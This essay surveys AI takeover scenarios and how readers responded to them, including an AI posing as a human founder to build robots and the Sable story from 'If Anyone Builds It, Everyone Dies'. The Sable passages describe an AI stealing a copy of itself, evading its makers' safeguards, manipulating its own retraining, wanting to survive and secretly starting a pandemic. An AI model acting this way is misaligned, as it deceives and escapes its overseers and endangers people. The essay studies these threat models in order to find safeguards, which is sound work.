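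### Readers who asked for a story

Persuasion raises much the same problem. The readers whose reactions follow chose to read about AI risk and write down their thoughts, so their reactions can't show how a scenario would affect the public. An experiment would have to give some people the argument alone and others the argument with a scenario, then ask both groups for their views again some weeks later. Even if the scenario made people more worried, it would not be evidence of the risk, because Tversky and Kahneman's subjects also judged an event more likely when a cause made it easier to imagine.

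*Set Sail For Fail?* aims to give a concrete story without science fiction. Many well-known scenarios relied on tiny self-copying machines, an AI that rapidly improves itself, or one that can talk anybody into anything. People who found these absurd tended to dismiss the whole risk. The essay therefore excludes all three and considers what an AI could do with only speed, a perfect memory and superior planning. To concentrate on whether the AI could win, the essay also assumes that safety research has failed and that somebody has told the AI to make the Earth uninhabitable.

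In one of the resulting sketches, the AI steals an identity, opens a company online and poses as its founder, a reclusive engineer who has inherited money and wants to build robots. It hires a chief of staff who never meets the founder. It also invents colleagues who exist only in the company's chat system, so that the staff won't wonder how so few people get so much done. Eventually the robots can run the factory themselves.

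The essayist learned from writing such sketches that, without miraculous technology, the AI needs either human helpers or many capable robots, so it has to keep people alive and working for a long time. That gives people chances to stop it. The essayist concluded that better cybersecurity and biosecurity, and cooperation among the owners of large computers, might be more achievable than AI that is certain to do no harm, and suggested acting out a takeover in great detail as a first step.

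A reader of the draft objected that adapting the world to unsafe AI was like building taller highway barriers to deal with dangerous self-driving cars. The essayist agreed that it would ideally be easier to make one system safe than to adapt the whole world, but replied that some people will build unsafe systems on purpose. The conclusion also follows partly from the premise, because a story that begins by assuming alignment has failed leaves only forms of resilience as remedies.

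The essayist also accepted Cotra's assumptions about how companies would train Alex, but questioned the step in her story where Alex comes to understand its own situation. The rest of the story seemed to follow from that step. The essayist argued that a system could know everything about machine learning without ever thinking that it was itself a machine learning model. Some Anthropic employees who heard this objection either agreed or saw nothing obviously wrong with it. The essayist proposed asking a model about itself, for example what value one of its internal numbers had a moment ago.

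Later evidence has mostly favoured Cotra on this point. An early version of GPT-4 did well on Ngo's questions about itself, and some newer models notice when they are being tested. These models may well fail the essayist's question about internal numbers, but Cotra's argument doesn't depend on their passing it. A student can learn what a professor likes to read without knowing anything about neurons. The story helped here even though it didn't persuade the essayist, because it narrowed a general doubt about AI risk to one step that researchers could investigate.

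A number in a story can be checked in the same way. Holden Karnofsky had estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. The essayist tried the reasoning on GPT-3, using a figure of 1,024 processors for its training. They have enough computing power for roughly 80,000 copies that each write one word-fragment a second. But a copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes of memory and each processor has 32, so only

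1,024 × 32 / 350 ≈ 94

copies fit at once. The correction goes too far, because a single loaded copy of a model can handle many conversations at the same time. Still, it moved the argument on to something one can calculate. The essayist then added that the number hardly mattered, since one very capable system would be dangerous enough.

### A request for a messier picture

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and will serve them less once AI can provide these things. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, one of them describes how listeners avoid this conclusion. When told that people will lose their economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state will no longer depend on taxpayers, they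 answer that culture and democracy will restrain it. Each answer is reasonable, but it relies on another institution with the same weakness.

One reader liked the paper but wanted "an ambitious (if incomplete) and partly arbitrary picture" of how the abstract arguments might play out. The reader suggested that if somebody objects that the state will deal with the problem, one should work out what the state might look like in five years. Researchers who were pessimistic about alignment had already had to give detailed examples, because few people accepted their abstract arguments until they did.

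Another participant answered that concrete stories are hard to use when each is so unlikely, and put the chance of anything even roughly like their own attempt at one at 0.1 percent. A third couldn't see how people would lose everything if every AI system obeyed its owner. Someone described a future in which AI workers fill the universe and competition has worn away nearly everything that the few remaining humans once cared about. The third participant replied that those humans would still be in control unless AI systems had gained strong property rights. The two did not agree, but by discussing even this rough picture they had narrowed the question to who would own what the AI systems earn.

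Some people don't need a threat-model story to be persuaded. One commenter had received a link to the argument from an acquaintance in a fairly senior job at one of the largest technology companies. The acquaintance seemed convinced and badly shaken, but the commenter didn't say whether this changed what the acquaintance did at work.

### The reception of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on a scenario about an AI called Sable. While a company runs it on hard mathematics problems for sixteen hours, it starts to think in a way the company's safeguards don't recognize. It later steals a copy of itself, gathers money and human helpers, and secretly starts a pandemic. People give it more and more computing power in the hope of a cure, until it no longer needs them.

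*I enjoyed most of IABIED* called the first two parts of the book, which include this scenario, the best available introduction to the danger for general readers, but the reviewer was not persuaded that everyone would die. Another reader, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had hoped for great detail on how modern AI works and why advanced versions would be dangerous, and was disappointed.

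Scott Alexander, who had helped to write *AI 2027*, recommended the book in *Book Review* but disliked its scenario, in which Sable becomes far more intelligent when it runs on many processors at once. This depends on a technique that Alexander thinks doesn't exist yet. He found this technique suspiciously convenient, because it produces the sudden leap that Yudkowsky and Soares expect and more moderate researchers don't. He also thought that every dramatic twist gave readers another chance to decide that the story sounded crazy. Extra detail made the story of Linda the bank teller more convincing because it fit what readers already expected, but details that don't fit make a story less convincing.

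In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a social scientist with a background in national security, who had thought little about AI risk, describes how reading the book partly changed their mind. The reviewer had considered extinction by AI about as worthy of attention as an asteroid strike, and had suspected AI executives of using it as advertising. After reading the book, the reviewer was unsure. The reviewer attributes this change to the evident sincerity of Yudkowsky and Soares, their willingness to threaten the industry's profits, and their argument that nobody knows how close dangerous AI is, whereas the book's scenario mostly raised new doubts.

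The reviewer asked why Sable should want to survive, when the first part of the book had argued that nobody can predict what an AI will want. Bostrom's answer is that survival helps with almost any goal. The reviewer then asked what exactly would be trying to survive, which Bostrom's answer doesn't settle. Copies of Sable cooperate to preserve the numbers they share, but human twins share their genes and don't automatically cooperate. The reviewer also asked why there should be no period in which an AI might defeat humanity but might also lose. People often start fights too early, and an AI desperate to avoid retraining might do the same, which would give everyone a warning.

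*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) uses the scenario to find practical safeguards, since people could strengthen every obstacle that Sable overcomes. Researchers could stop when an AI begins to think in a language they can't interpret, companies could guard their models better, and biological laboratories could tighten their security. Cheaper AI systems could read a powerful one's messages and memories for signs of a plot. Garfinkel had wanted a story to serve this purpose, and this one does so even if the reader finds its ending unlikely.

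Kraus also complained that the world around Sable doesn't change in response to AI. It has no meaningful regulation, hundreds of companies adopt Sable without question, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. By the time such a system exists, lost jobs, fraud and earlier accidents may have made the public and governments much more alert. The complaint is fair for most of the story but less fair for the safety testing, because Sable's makers use several safeguards that had worked on earlier models.

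Collier's review *More Was Possible* (2025) argues that the details of a takeover story matter a great deal, because slightly different stories call for quite different research and laws. Yudkowsky and Soares want to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best processors of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier argues that this proposal follows from their beliefs that a single AI will suddenly pull ahead, that no other system could keep it in check, and that it could improve its own code until it hardly needed more hardware. Their book spends whole chapters on what such an AI would want but very little space on how anyone would come to build it. Yudkowsky answered that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap, but Collier doesn't accept this. The reply *Contra Collier on IABIED* calls her review disappointing but agrees that details matter.

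Her point fits the DeepMind plan well. Shah's team expects abilities to grow without large jumps, so it proposes to test its methods on each new generation of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think everything has to work on the first real attempt, so they propose to stop. Both sides take misaligned superhuman AI seriously, and much of their disagreement about what to do comes from their different models of how AI will develop.

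### Preparing for the wrong system

A video version of the scenario shows how easily the system in a story can change while the plot stays the same. Its producers, AI in Context, list the changes they made to fit the story into 40 minutes and to make Sable more like current AI.

| | Sable in the book | Sable in the video |
|---|---|---|
| How it reasons | Mostly in long lists of numbers | In the word-fragments that language models use |
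| How it uses many processors | As a single mind during the sixteen-hour run | As many separate copies |
| How it changes itself | It shapes its answers so that the company's next round of training strengthens the thoughts it wants to keep | It retrains itself directly |

The producers say their version shows that a dangerous situation might not require any major breakthrough. It shows only that someone can tell the story without one, because writers control what happens next and can let a weaker system succeed by making its opponents a little slower. The shared ending is not a second piece of evidence for the danger, since both versions tell the same fictional story.

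The differences matter most to anyone trying to stop Sable. In the video's version, guards could read Sable's reasoning, intercept messages between its copies, and block its access to the tools it needs to retrain itself. In the book's version, guards would find little readable reasoning and no messages between copies during the sixteen-hour run, and the company would do the retraining itself. They could intercept messages only later, after the company releases a consumer version and its copies start to contact one another.
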